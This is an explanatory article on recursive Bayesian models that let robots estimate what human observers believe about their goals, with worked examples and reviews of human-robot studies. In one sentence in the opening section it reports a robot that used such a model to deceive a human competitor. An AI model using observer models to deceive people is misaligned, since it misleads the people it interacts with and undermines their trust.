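# How an agent can estimate what an observer thinks it intends: recursive Bayesian models

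## Beliefs about beliefs, and how goals are inferred from actions

An agent, usually a robot or a computer program, can use a recursive Bayesian model of an observer to estimate what someone watching it takes its goals and abilities to be. Research on these models spans robotics and cognitive science. Cognitive scientists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others *theory of mind*. The models are recursive because the agent's beliefs include a model of the observer's beliefs about the agent. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

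Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe people who have to walk past a robotic arm that is placing objects into a box. Someone confident that the arm will stay near the box takes the short way and passes close by, while someone who suspects that it might change tasks and swing somewhere new leaves a wide gap. Both want to get to the other side, and the arm may be doing exactly the same thing in front of each of them, but their paths differ because their expectations differ. The width of the gap is therefore some evidence of what the walker expects.

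Call the arm the *agent* and the walker the *observer*. The observer's belief about the agent, for example "it will go on packing this box", is a *first-order belief*. The agent's belief about that belief is a *second-order belief*. Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, write the nesting out as a chain, which in plain words runs: the agent thinks that the observer thinks that the agent wants G. The agent may in fact want something else. Persiani and Hellström also note that the inner belief belongs to the observer and that the robot has no access to it, which is why the robot needs an estimate at all. ("Thinks" is a convenience where the agent is a machine. It means that a program stores probabilities for what the observer might believe, and updates them.)

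The inner belief can also be about what the agent knows or how capable it is, rather than about its goal. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) study a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher. The inner belief there is the teacher's belief about what the program already knows.

The most obvious reason for an agent to estimate what an observer thinks it intends is to avoid collisions. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that means to merge while the driver alongside assumes it will stay in its lane. To recognize the danger, the car must estimate what the driver expects it to do, as well as where the driver wants to go. The estimate can also help correct misunderstandings. If the teacher in the card-sorting task believes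 that the learner has grasped something it has not, a learner that detects the gap can tell the teacher. The estimate also helps a system interpret feedback, since what people tell it depends on how they picture it. Brooks and Szafir cite a recommender system that interprets its users' feedback in this way. The same mathematics can also be used to deceive, and they cite a robot that used a second-order model to fool a human competitor.

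### Inverse planning

To estimate what the observer believes, the agent needs a model of how the observer forms beliefs from the agent's actions. Much of this literature builds on the model of human judgement that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They compare it with the familiar description of vision as "inverse graphics". Computer graphics produces an image from a scene, and vision infers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning produces actions from a goal, and an observer infers the goal from the actions.

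The account first requires a forward model. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision problem, a standard formalism that specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the effects and costs of those actions. In their mazes, the cost of a step is its length, standing still also has a cost, and costs stop once the agent reaches its goal. A planner then computes Q_g(s, a) for each candidate goal g, state s and action a. This is the value, to an agent pursuing g, of the state that action a leads to, minus the cost of a. Q is therefore higher for steps along a short path to the goal than for detours.

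A perfectly rational agent would always take the action with the highest Q. Real agents do not, and an observer who assumed perfection would have to rule out a goal for good after one stray step. An earlier paper, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, therefore adopts a "soft" principle of rationality:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a))

The left side is the probability that an agent in state s with goal g takes action a. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing the right side by its sum over all the actions available in s gives probabilities that add up to one. This model, called *noisy rationality* or Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions exponentially more likely but no action certain.

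The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. At β = 1, an action whose Q is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and at β = 3 it is about 20 times as likely. As β grows further, the agent almost always chooses the best action. A value of β means little without the units of Q, because doubling every Q value has the same effect as doubling β.

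Bayes' rule turns this around. The observer starts with a prior P(g), the probability of each goal before seeing anything, and multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did. After t actions the observer's belief in goal g is

b_t(g) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(a_t | s_t, g)

with the results rescaled to add up to one over the goals. Steps that fit two goals equally well leave the odds between them where they were. What the agent could have done and did not do counts as well, because the alternatives enter through the division by the sum. Baker and colleagues (2009) have a maze in which a wall blocks the way and the direct route to one of the goals leads through a gap in it. An agent that walks round the wall has passed up the short cut. Under that goal the detour was improbable, so the goal loses probability, even at a moment when the agent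 is still getting nearer to it.

The observer can also use its belief about the agent's goal to predict the agent's next action. The probability of action a is the sum over all goals g of P(a | s, g) × b_t(g), which weights the action's probability under each goal by how likely the observer thinks that goal is. The walker steers by where the arm will move next, so the arm's goal matters to the walker only for making this prediction.

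How the observer interprets odd behaviour depends on which goals the model allows. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. If every goal must be a single fixed destination, the model can explain her behaviour only as an erratic pursuit of that destination, with a low β. If goals can change along the way, it can explain her behaviour as a change of mind. If a goal can include an errand, the explanation can be that she had just posted a letter. The version with changing goals has a parameter for the probability that the agent drops its goal after any given action. The inference uses the whole path when this parameter is zero, but only the latest move when it is one. In the latter case, it reduces to the simple rule that the agent is probably headed for whatever it last moved towards.

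All this rests on assumptions that Baker and colleagues state. Their observer assumes that costs depend on the distance travelled, that actions have their intended effects, and that what it is watching is an intentional agent. They also assume that the agent sees the whole environment correctly. A later model by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, drops the assumption that the agent sees everything and jointly infers what the agent has perceived, what it believes and what it wants.

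The noise term is a harder problem. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) objects that most models of this family account for mistakes only as random slips in single actions. This leaves out a person who forgot a step, or who planned badly and then carried out the bad plan without a slip. The parameter β is also ambiguous. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), in which a robot predicts a human, treats β as the robot's confidence in its own predictive model, and β falls when the person does something that had a low probability under the model. A low β may therefore mean that the agent is erratic, or that the agent is sensible but its real goal is missing from the list. These two cases can look much alike from outside, but they need different remedies.

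### Three quantities to keep apart

The agent's real goal, written g_A, is the simplest of the three. The agent has it and normally has no need to infer it.

The observer's belief b assigns a probability b(g) to each candidate goal g. This belief can be badly wrong about g_A even when the observer reasons correctly. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) notes that robots do not know people's objectives and infer them from behaviour, and that people do the same with robots, so a robot's actions change what people believe about it.

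The agent's distribution over that belief, μ(b), gives the probability the agent assigns to each possible b. Reducing μ to a single number loses information. Suppose the candidate goals are the kitchen and the store room. The agent might be certain that the observer is undecided, with b(kitchen) = 0.5. Or it might think the observer is equally likely to be 90% sure of the kitchen or 90% sure of the store room. The average of b(kitchen) is 0.5 in both cases. But in the second case the observer is ready to act on a firm expectation, which may be wrong, and a single reaction from the observer could give the agent strong evidence of which expectation it holds.

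Since b is a list of probabilities, there are infinitely many possible b's, and no program can keep a separate entry for each. Callaghan and colleagues instead keep a set of candidate models of the human. An *observer model* specifies the observer's prior, how the observer assumes the agent plans (the goals considered, the costs, β), and how the observer responds. Each candidate is an *observer type* m with a weight w(m), the probability that it describes the person present. If the agent knows what the observer has seen, the calculation above gives one belief b_m for each type, and μ places weight w(m) on b_m.

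The agent's estimate depends a good deal on which candidate goals the designer lists. Persiani and Hellström argue that the agent should evaluate its actions inside the model the observer has of it, which may differ from the model the agent plans with. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) simplifies this by giving the robot's own model and the user's supposed model of the robot the same variables and letting only the probabilities differ. The robot can then compare the two directly and see which part needs explaining. The paper acknowledges that this assumes the user has taken in a model of the same form as the robot's own. Parekh and colleagues doubt that people's predictions are this fine-grained. They hypothesise that a driver recognises a pattern, such as "merging" or "staying in lane", and predicts roughly from there, without anticipating individual steering angles. If they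 are right, the list of candidate goals should be short and coarse, whatever the agent's planner uses internally.

### Open-loop and closed-loop modelling

The agent can update its estimate of the observer's belief when it acts and when the observer responds. An *open-loop* model uses only the agent's own actions and ignores the observer's responses. In the *prediction step*, the agent simulates the observer's inference by assuming a prior and updating it on the actions the observer has presumably seen. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) gives an example in which a person expects a robot to be able only to walk and then sees it fly. The simulated belief shifts towards models of the robot in which it can fly.

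Brooks and Szafir point out that such a model must assume what the observer believed at the start and what the observer has noticed since. It must also assume how the observer reasons, including the value of β. These assumptions may be roughly right in a laboratory where the experimenter has briefed everyone. But a person walking down a corridor may have met a clumsier robot last week, or may be looking at a phone, and an open-loop agent cannot find this out.

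A *closed-loop* model adds a *correction step*. After the observer responds in some way r, the agent changes the weights of the observer types according to how well each of them foretold the response:

w_new(m) ∝ w(m) × P(r | m)

The correction step applies Bayes' rule again, this time to the agent's estimate of what the observer believes. In Brooks and Szafir's version, P(r | m) is also noisily rational: walkers are more likely to take steps that benefit them, given how they expect the robot to move. The same formula can thus model both how the observer interprets the agent and how the agent interprets the observer. Callaghan and colleagues give more weight to models of the teacher whose expected actions match what the teacher does, while *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses a person's answers to test questions. The term "closing the loop"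 can be confusing, because *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) uses it to mean that the robot tells its human teacher what it has learned. That sends information to the human, whereas the correction step brings information from the human to the agent.

The agent doesn't need to know the observer's prior, because the correction step can weigh several candidate priors against each other. But this step also assumes a response rule, which links what the observer believes to what the observer does. A walker who leaves a wide gap may fear the arm, but may also be avoiding a wet patch on the floor or heading for a goal further to the left. Brooks and Szafir address the last possibility by inferring the walker's goal jointly with the walker's view of the robot, which means estimating more unknowns from the same few steps.

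Their own formulation leaves out the prediction step. It starts from equal weights and assumes that the walker's view of the robot stays fixed throughout the encounter, which is reasonable for a few seconds in a corridor but much less so for an afternoon of working together. They propose combining the two steps by first predicting the observer's belief from what the observer has seen, then revising that prediction based on what the observer does.

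## Simulating what the observer infers from the agent's behaviour

In the prediction step, the agent works out how its latest action has changed the observer's belief. The program needs the belief that the observer held before the action, some account of what the observer could see, and the observer's idea of how the agent plans. That last item supplies P(a | s, g), which most models take from the noisily rational formula. The new belief is then

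b_t(g) ∝ b_{t−1}(g) × P(a_t | s_t, g)

rescaled as before. This gives the same answer as multiplying the probabilities of all the actions so far, but it handles one action at a time. The belief after one action serves as the prior for the next, so the program can forget the path and store a single probability for each goal. The shortcut requires the goal to stay the same. If the observer thinks the agent may change its mind, the program has to move a little probability between the goals before each multiplication.

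When there are several observer types, the program repeats the calculation for each. It doesn't change the types' weights, because the agent's own action provides no information about which type is watching.

The agent also has to keep its private knowledge out of the simulation. A robot knows where it is going, but the observer doesn't, so the robot's real goal must not influence b. Similarly, if the robot steers round a wet floor that its sensor has detected, the wet floor belongs in P(a | s, g) only if the observer knows about it. The formula describes the observer's theory of the robot, which may be wrong. Baker and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about people, who may assume that others act rationally in situations where they don't. A model that attributes this assumption to people would still predict their judgements correctly.

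### A worked example

A robot is on its way to A, and the only other goal the observer considers is B. The robot veers left. The observer would give that move a probability of 0.8 if the robot wanted A and 0.4 if it wanted B. The noisily rational formula with β = 1 would give these probabilities if the robot could only veer left or go straight on, and veering left were about 1.4 units of Q better than going straight when the goal is A and about 0.4 units worse when it is B.

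Suppose the observer is neutral, with a prior of 0.5 for A. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for B, so the posterior for A is 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. If the observer instead expects B and gives A a prior of only 0.1, the products are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for A and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for B, so the posterior for A is 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18.

| Observer type | Belief in A before | Belief in A after the robot veers left |
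|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Expects B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mean, if the types are equally likely | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Both observers reasoned correctly from the same move, which doubled their odds on A, from 1:1 to 2:1 for one and from 1:9 to 2:9 for the other. A robot that assumed a neutral observer would estimate the observer's belief in A at 0.67 and conclude that the observer had more or less understood. If the robot allowed for both types, it would get a mean of 0.42 and, more usefully, would know there is an even chance that the observer is still 82% sure of B.

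More evidence narrows the gap, but slowly. If every later move also doubled the odds of A, the observer who expects B would need four moves in total before favouring A, which may be too many in a corridor. That observer would then give A a probability of 0.64, and the neutral observer would give it 0.94.

The inference also depends on the observer's β. If the observer thinks the robot is twice as reliable, with β = 2 and the same Q values, the probabilities of veering left become 0.94 and 0.31, and the neutral observer's belief rises to 0.75. With β = 0.5, it rises only to 0.60. A robot that has the observer's prior right can therefore still misjudge what its move conveyed if it has the observer's β wrong.

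### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues (2009) tested inverse planning against human judgement in three experiments with animated mazes. In the first, 16 participants watched 99 clips of a dot moving across a grid containing three marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Each clip paused partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the others against it.

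The researchers compared the average ratings with three versions of inverse planning (a fixed goal, a changing goal and a subgoal on the way) and with a simple rule that uses only the last move. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths by the same alien and rated which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

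| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal earlier on the path | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last direction moved | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule in the bottom row does almost as well as the best planner in the first column. On most clips, all four models gave similar answers. Their answers differed in the maze with the gap in the wall, when the dot had gone round the wall and its latest steps fitted the upper and lower corners equally well. Participants rated the upper corner nearly twice as likely, because the dot had not taken the short cut to the lower one. The crude rule gave the two corners about equal probability. When the dot then turned towards the lower corner, participants switched to it at once, but the fixed-goal planner still gave the upper corner a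 higher probability because of the earlier steps.

People do seem to use the whole path and the routes not taken, at least when the latest move leaves the goal unclear. But no single planner fitted best in all three experiments. The changing-goal version did in the first two but failed in the third, where it treated each repeat of a detour as a new change of goal and predicted more such changes. The best-fitting β for the winning model also varied, from 2.0 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second value may be low partly because participants in that experiment read that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. If one sentence in the instructions can shift β, an agent has little reason to trust a value taken from another study.

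The 2017 experiments also took into account what the watched agent can see. In one scene, a student looking for lunch walks past a Korean food truck and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't in the scene. Sixteen participants rated desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes of this kind. The full model correlated at 0.91 with their ratings of desire and at 0.78 with their ratings of belief. The correlations were 0.72 and −0.02 for a version in which the student always knows where the trucks are, and 0.75 and 0.10 for one in which walking takes no effort.

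The result was closer when the full model was compared with a formula based on the direction of movement, with ten weights fitted to the ratings. The formula reached 0.62 on desires and 0.77 on beliefs. The second score was practically level with the full model's, although the formula's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. A second experiment separated the two more clearly, using 176 people recruited online who inferred where three hidden food carts were from the way someone searched for them. The full model reached 0.91 and the movement formula 0.61.

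These fits are good, and they are better evidence than most observer models have. But they are fits to a group average, and a model can match the average closely while being wrong about everyone in the group, just as nobody in the worked example has a belief of 0.42. People's judgements also seem to be coarser than the model's predictions. Baker and colleagues (2017) sorted their scenes into seven types, such as "checks the far spot and comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions about desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07), and its predictions about beliefs were somewhat related (0.28). This is consistent with Parekh and colleagues' hypothesis of coarse patterns.

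### Learning what a robot cares about

The observer may want to know more than the agent's destination. A passenger in a self-driving car knows where it is going but not whether it will cut in front of another car or brake and merge behind. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, modelled the passenger as inferring the car's objective from examples of its driving. The objective is a set of weights θ on features such as distance to the other car, acceleration and turning. The prediction step is the same as before, with θ in place of g. The car uses this step to choose which traffic situations to demonstrate, so that the simulated passenger ends up giving the true θ the highest probability.

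Huang and colleagues mainly studied how exact the simulated passenger should be. An exact reasoner discards every θ for which the observed trajectory isn't optimal. A single well-chosen example was enough for it to identify the right θ, because every other θ would have produced an at least slightly different trajectory. People can't see differences that small, so the researchers also built approximate reasoners. Some keep a candidate θ as long as its optimal trajectory lies within a set distance of the observed one. Others weight each θ by e^(−λd), where d is the distance and λ sets how fast the weight falls as d grows. The distance could be the loss of reward, the physical gap between the two paths, or whether the car followed the same strategy, such as merging in front. Using the exponential weight with loss of reward as the distance is equivalent to the usual noisily rational observer.

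The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept 161. Each watched examples chosen for one of the simulated passengers. They then picked which of four trajectories matched the car's style in six new situations, and said how sure they were. Examples chosen for most of the approximate models taught people little better than those chosen for the exact one. The best approximate model, which used physical distance and a strict cut-off, beat the exact one (p = 0.025), but the researchers had picked it out of five using the same data, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Loss of reward was the worst of the three distances, though the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). This is weak evidence against the formula that most of this literature uses by default.

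Even the best model did not significantly outperform randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). When Huang and colleagues looked into why, they found that people who had seen the car merge in front of others, but never behind, tended to think that it always merged in front. These people did worse on cases where it merged behind than people who had seen neither strategy. None of the models accounted for this tendency, since a Bayesian passenger would have understood that the choice depends on where the other car is. When the researchers also required the examples to include each strategy at least once, the model narrowly outperformed the random set (p = 0.049). They suggest that people may partly be learning what the car does without inferring why.

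The study measures how well participants learned from the examples, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed along the way. Brooks and Szafir class the method as open-loop, meaning that the car gets no feedback about those beliefs.

### Observer models learned from data

Researchers wrote all of these observers by hand, based on their own ideas of how people reason. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes training a neural network as the observer instead. The network takes a point on the robot's path and a possible goal, and scores passing through that point on the way to that goal. The program adds up each goal's scores along the path, takes the exponential of each total, and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to get that goal's probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make these probabilities match a target, ideally the share of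 people who guess each goal after watching the path. Because the network scores one goal at a time, it also works in scenes with more or fewer goals than the training scenes had.

The experiments, however, used no guesses from people. Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 random movements of a simulated robot arm above a table with cubes on it, and labelled them with four existing hand-written formulas. With the cubes in new positions, the network agreed with the formulas between 87.5% and 100% of the time. T-REX, a rival method that learns from rankings, agreed 78% to 88% of the time. This shows that one network design can imitate four formulas based on assumptions about people. It is still unknown whether the network can predict what people would actually guess. Collecting the data to find out would be difficult, because the network needed about 10,000 different examples to reach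 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many to label by hand.

Using shares of guesses as the target has a further problem. Suppose half of a crowd is neutral, half expects B, and everyone sees the robot veer left. The neutral half give A a probability of 0.67 and guess A, while the other half give it 0.18 and guess B. The network learns to output 0.5 for A, which is neither group's belief nor the average of the two. Its output doesn't represent the prior separately, so an agent could not adjust it for the person present.

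More recent work has concentrated on generating the robot's motion. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses networks that turn random noise into a trajectory step by step, and aims to control how clearly the motion reveals the goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) argues that an earlier method of this kind, Legibility Diffuser, ignores how ambiguous the surroundings are and needs its settings tuned by hand. DUBIOUS, the planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), plans for several observers at once, but uses a model of the observer from earlier work, in which the observer picks whichever goal the path so far would reach most efficiently.

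*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) considers a robot that helps a person to steer. The robot has no goal of its own, and the user, who is the observer here, has to infer which goal the robot has attributed to them and how confident it is. A model of this observer has to include beliefs about the robot's confidence as well as about a destination.

### Where the simulation goes wrong

The observer's prior is the hardest input for the agent to look up. The experiments above help little, because their mazes gave participants hardly any reason to favour one goal at the outset. A real observer may have strong expectations, or may never have heard of the robot's goal, A. An observer who has never heard of A gives it a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero whatever the robot does. However often the robot veers left, this observer will interpret the movement as a clumsy route to B.

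The basic update also assumes that the observer saw the action. When the view is partial, the program should replace P(a | s, g) with the probability of the observation o under goal g, which is the sum over all actions a of P(o | a) × P(a | s, g). Someone standing directly behind the robot may be unable to tell veering left from going straight. If those are the only two moves, what this person sees has a probability of 1 under either goal, so the belief does not change. Wallkötter and colleagues describe a method by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa that projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view before judging how clear the motion is. The method also accounts for objects that block the view. Persiani and Hellström review planners that similarly use an observation model to work out what the observer perceives. All of these approaches require the robot to know where the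 observer is standing and which way they are facing.

Attention is harder to model than line of sight, because a person can face the robot without taking in what it does. Baker and colleagues (2009) left the dot's whole trail on the screen as a memory aid in their maze experiments, so their results provide little evidence about observers who look away or forget. Of Huang and colleagues' 191 paid participants, 30 could not say afterwards what the car's two possible goals had been. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, but a robot in a corridor cannot exclude inattentive observers. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) reports that distraction changes how legible robot motion affects people in hallways, yet its formula for the pedestrian's belief still uses the robot's actual motion as the evidence.

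A robot can allow for inattention by giving some probability to the possibility that the observer missed the move. If that probability is one half for either type of observer in the worked example, the robot has four beliefs to consider, 0.67 and 0.50 for the neutral observer and 0.18 and 0.10 for the one who expects B, and the mean drops from 0.42 to 0.36. But someone reading a phone misses several moves in a row, so a program that draws attention independently for each move will be too confident that the observer saw at least one of them. And since each belief becomes the prior for the next, an early mistake stays in the estimate. If a neutral observer misses four moves in a row while the robot assumes full attention, the robot estimates the observer's belief in A at 0.94 when it is still 0.5, and the prediction step cannot reveal the error.

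## Correcting the estimate from what the observer does

The observer's behaviour can reveal such an error. If a robot's simulation estimates that the observer is 94% sure the robot is heading for A, but the observer then steps aside to clear the way to B, some part of the simulation is probably wrong. The correction step calculates how far and in which direction this response should move the estimate.

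### The full filter

The agent stores a simulated belief b_m and a weight w(m) for each observer type m. After the observer sees the agent act and makes a response r, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Each type's new weight is proportional to its weight just before the response times the probability that an observer of that type would respond with r, given everything that has happened so far.

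Two assumptions make this easy to compute. The agent's own action leaves the weights as they were. And the observer's response depends on the agent's past actions only through the belief they have led to, so the program can compute the probability of the response from b_m and forget the history. The rule is then

w_new(m) = w(m) × P(r | b_m) / Σ_k w(k) × P(r | b_k)

where the sum runs over all the types k. A program that uses this rule goes through the following steps.

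1. Choose the observer types. Give each one a starting belief b_m, which is its prior over the agent's goals, and a weight w(m), so that the weights add up to one.
2. Let the agent act.
3. Prediction: update each type's belief b_m on the action. Leave the weights alone.
4. Wait for the observer's response r, and compute P(r | b_m) for each type from the beliefs in step 3.
5. Correction: multiply each weight by P(r | b_m) and divide by the total. Leave the beliefs alone.
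6. Read off the estimate μ from the weights and beliefs. If a single number will do, take the weighted mean.
7. Go back to step 2.

In the running example, the robot has veered left and considers two types of observer equally likely. A neutral observer would now be 67% sure of A, and one who expected B would be 18% sure. The robot asks where the observer thinks it is heading, and the observer says "it is going to B". If people name each goal with a probability equal to their belief in it, the neutral observer would say B with probability 0.33 and the other with probability 0.82. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17 and 0.5 × 0.82 ≈ 0.41, and dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.29 and 0.71. The robot's mean estimate of the observer's belief in A falls from 0.42 to 0.29 × 0.67 + 0.71 × 0.18 ≈ 0.32.

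The observer's reply tells the robot something about the observer's belief without changing that belief. If the observer had said A, the mean would have risen to 0.56. The table continues the example for one more round, in which the robot veers left again and the observer gives the same reply.

| Event | Neutral: belief in A | Neutral: weight | Expects B: belief in A | Expects B: weight | Mean belief in A |
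|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Robot veers left | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Observer says B | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Robot veers left | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Observer says B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.36 |

The filter needs both steps because the robot's moves change the beliefs and the observer's replies change the weights. A robot that only predicted would still have a mean of 0.42 after the first reply, and would keep treating the two types as equally likely however often the observer said B. A robot that only corrected would judge the reply against outdated beliefs, 0.50 for the neutral observer and 0.10 for the other, and would arrive at a mean of 0.24, ignoring that its own move had pushed both types towards A.

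### What the correction step takes for granted

The result depends heavily on the response rule, P(r | b_m). If people always name the goal they think more likely, a neutral observer would certainly have said A at this point. The reply "B" then leaves only the type that expects B, and the estimate drops to 0.18. A rule this strict is risky because a slip of the tongue can reduce the right type's weight to zero, and multiplying by later likelihoods cannot raise it again. *When Shall I Be Empathetic?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) deals with the same problem in simulated traffic by mixing a small share of the original prior back in after each update, so that no possibility stays at zero.

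The rule also treats each response as independent evidence. Suppose the robot asks the same question twice without moving in between. The formula would raise the weight of the type that expects B from 0.71 to 0.86, but most people would repeat what they had said, and the robot would learn almost nothing from the second answer. A program can avoid this by making the second response depend on the first as well as on the belief, but this makes the response rule more complicated.

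The correction step can only reweight the types on the robot's list. In the case where a neutral observer misses four moves in a row, the robot's model gives the reply "B" a probability of just 0.06. If the robot considers only an attentive neutral observer, this reply changes nothing, because a single type always has a weight of one. If the robot had also given a weight of 5% to a neutral observer who missed all four moves, the reply would raise that weight to 31%.

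Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, treat the more general case in which neither party knows what the other has perceived. They divide the update into the same two steps and illustrate it with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Two players listen for its growl, and each hears it from the correct side 85% of the time. A player with no other information who hears a growl on the left becomes 85% sure that the tiger is there. To estimate what the second player thinks, the first has to consider both sounds the second might have heard. The second player is either 85% sure of the left door or 85% sure of the right, and the first player's odds on these two possibilities are about three to one in favour of the left.

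The correction step in their version also covers responses that the agent perceives only indirectly. For example, a player may hear a creak, which could mean that the other player has opened a door. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the actions that might have caused the sound.

The same correction applies when the observer may have missed the robot's move. In the running example, if the observer is equally likely to have seen or missed the move, the reply "B" raises the probability that they missed it from 0.50 to 0.55 and the probability that they expected B from 0.50 to 0.67. The robot can therefore also use the filter to learn about the observer's attention, though slowly. The number of versions doubles with each move that the observer may have missed, and nesting beliefs more deeply requires still more computation.

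### A test with known beliefs

In the running example, the robot asks a question. Brooks and Szafir regard direct questions as intrusive and possibly inefficient, so their 2019 study tested whether a program could instead use people's movements to identify which model of a robot they had in mind. The page for their project, University of Colorado Boulder's *Robot Self-Awareness*, calls these movements "passive communication" about what people think of the robot.

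The program uses a simplified version of the interactive POMDP, a framework set out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011). A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state of the world and has to keep a belief about it. In the interactive version, the state also includes models of other agents, which may have beliefs of their own.

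Brooks and Szafir assume that the person and the robot both see everything, and reduce the person's model of the robot to a rule m that gives the probability of each robot move in each situation. From m they compute Q(s, m, a), the value of step a to a person in situation s who expects the robot to follow m. The probability that the person takes step a is proportional to exp(Q(s, m, a)). Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives the probability of the whole walk under m, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of m given the walk.

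The Q values depend on how much people mind a detour. Brooks and Szafir assumed a reward for reaching the goal, a cost for each move and a discount on later rewards. They tried different combinations on the walks of ten participants and kept the one that made those walks most probable. It had a reward of 30, a cost of 3 per move and a discount of 5% per step. The formula has no separate β because increasing the reward and cost in proportion has the same effect as raising β.

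The researchers recruited 102 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used ten for fitting and the other 92 for the test. Each participant steered a character across a grid to one of three goals in the top row. They took turns with a virtual robot that started somewhere in the middle, and had to get past it without a collision. The robot followed one of four strategies: standing still, moving at random, heading for the participant's starting place, or chasing the participant. Everyone met all four strategies in random order and completed five successful walks with each, for a total of 1,840 walks in the test.

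Brooks and Szafir had to know what participants expected of the robot to score the program's guesses, so they taught participants what to expect. Before each set of walks, participants read a description of the robot's strategy and practised with it once. They then had to predict which way the robot would move next in a sample situation. Anyone who got this wrong reread the description and tried again.

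The program was given the goal each participant was heading for. It started with equal probabilities for the four strategies and picked the most probable one at the end of each walk. Its choice was correct in 45.2% of walks, compared with 25% by chance. The correct strategy was among its top two in 78.5% of walks, compared with 50% by chance. For each strategy, the program's most frequent choice was the correct one.

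Most of its mistakes came from confusing the robot that stood still with the one heading for a fixed place, or the random robot with the one that chased people. Brooks and Szafir describe the first pair as "safe" to pass closely, because participants could easily avoid a robot that stayed put or followed a known route, and the second pair as "unsafe", because either robot might suddenly step into the participant's path. The correction step can only separate beliefs that lead to different behaviour. Someone who expects the robot to stand still and someone who expects it to walk to a known spot can both pass close by, so their steps are about equally probable under either model and the weights hardly change.

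The two scores fit this account. The program was fairly good at narrowing four strategies to two, but only slightly better than chance at choosing between those two. When the right strategy was among the top two, the program put it first 58% of the time (45.2 out of 78.5), compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough for a robot to predict how much room people will leave. But the robot would not know whether someone thinks it is erratic or hostile, which could matter a good deal if it is about to offer them help.

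It is hard to know what these figures imply for a real corridor. Every robot did what the participants had been told it would do, so nobody in the study held a mistaken belief, which is what a robot most needs to detect. The program was also given the participant's goal, and its list of four strategies included the right one. It gave its answer only at the end of the walk, after the participant had passed the robot. On the other hand, the program judged each walk separately. A robot that met the same person several times could carry the weights over between meetings and might do better.

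Brooks and Szafir treat each step as an independent choice, which causes the same problem as asking a question twice. A person who decides at the start to swing wide has made one decision, but the program counts it as new evidence at every step. This doesn't necessarily change which strategy is rated most probable, but it could make the probabilities too extreme.

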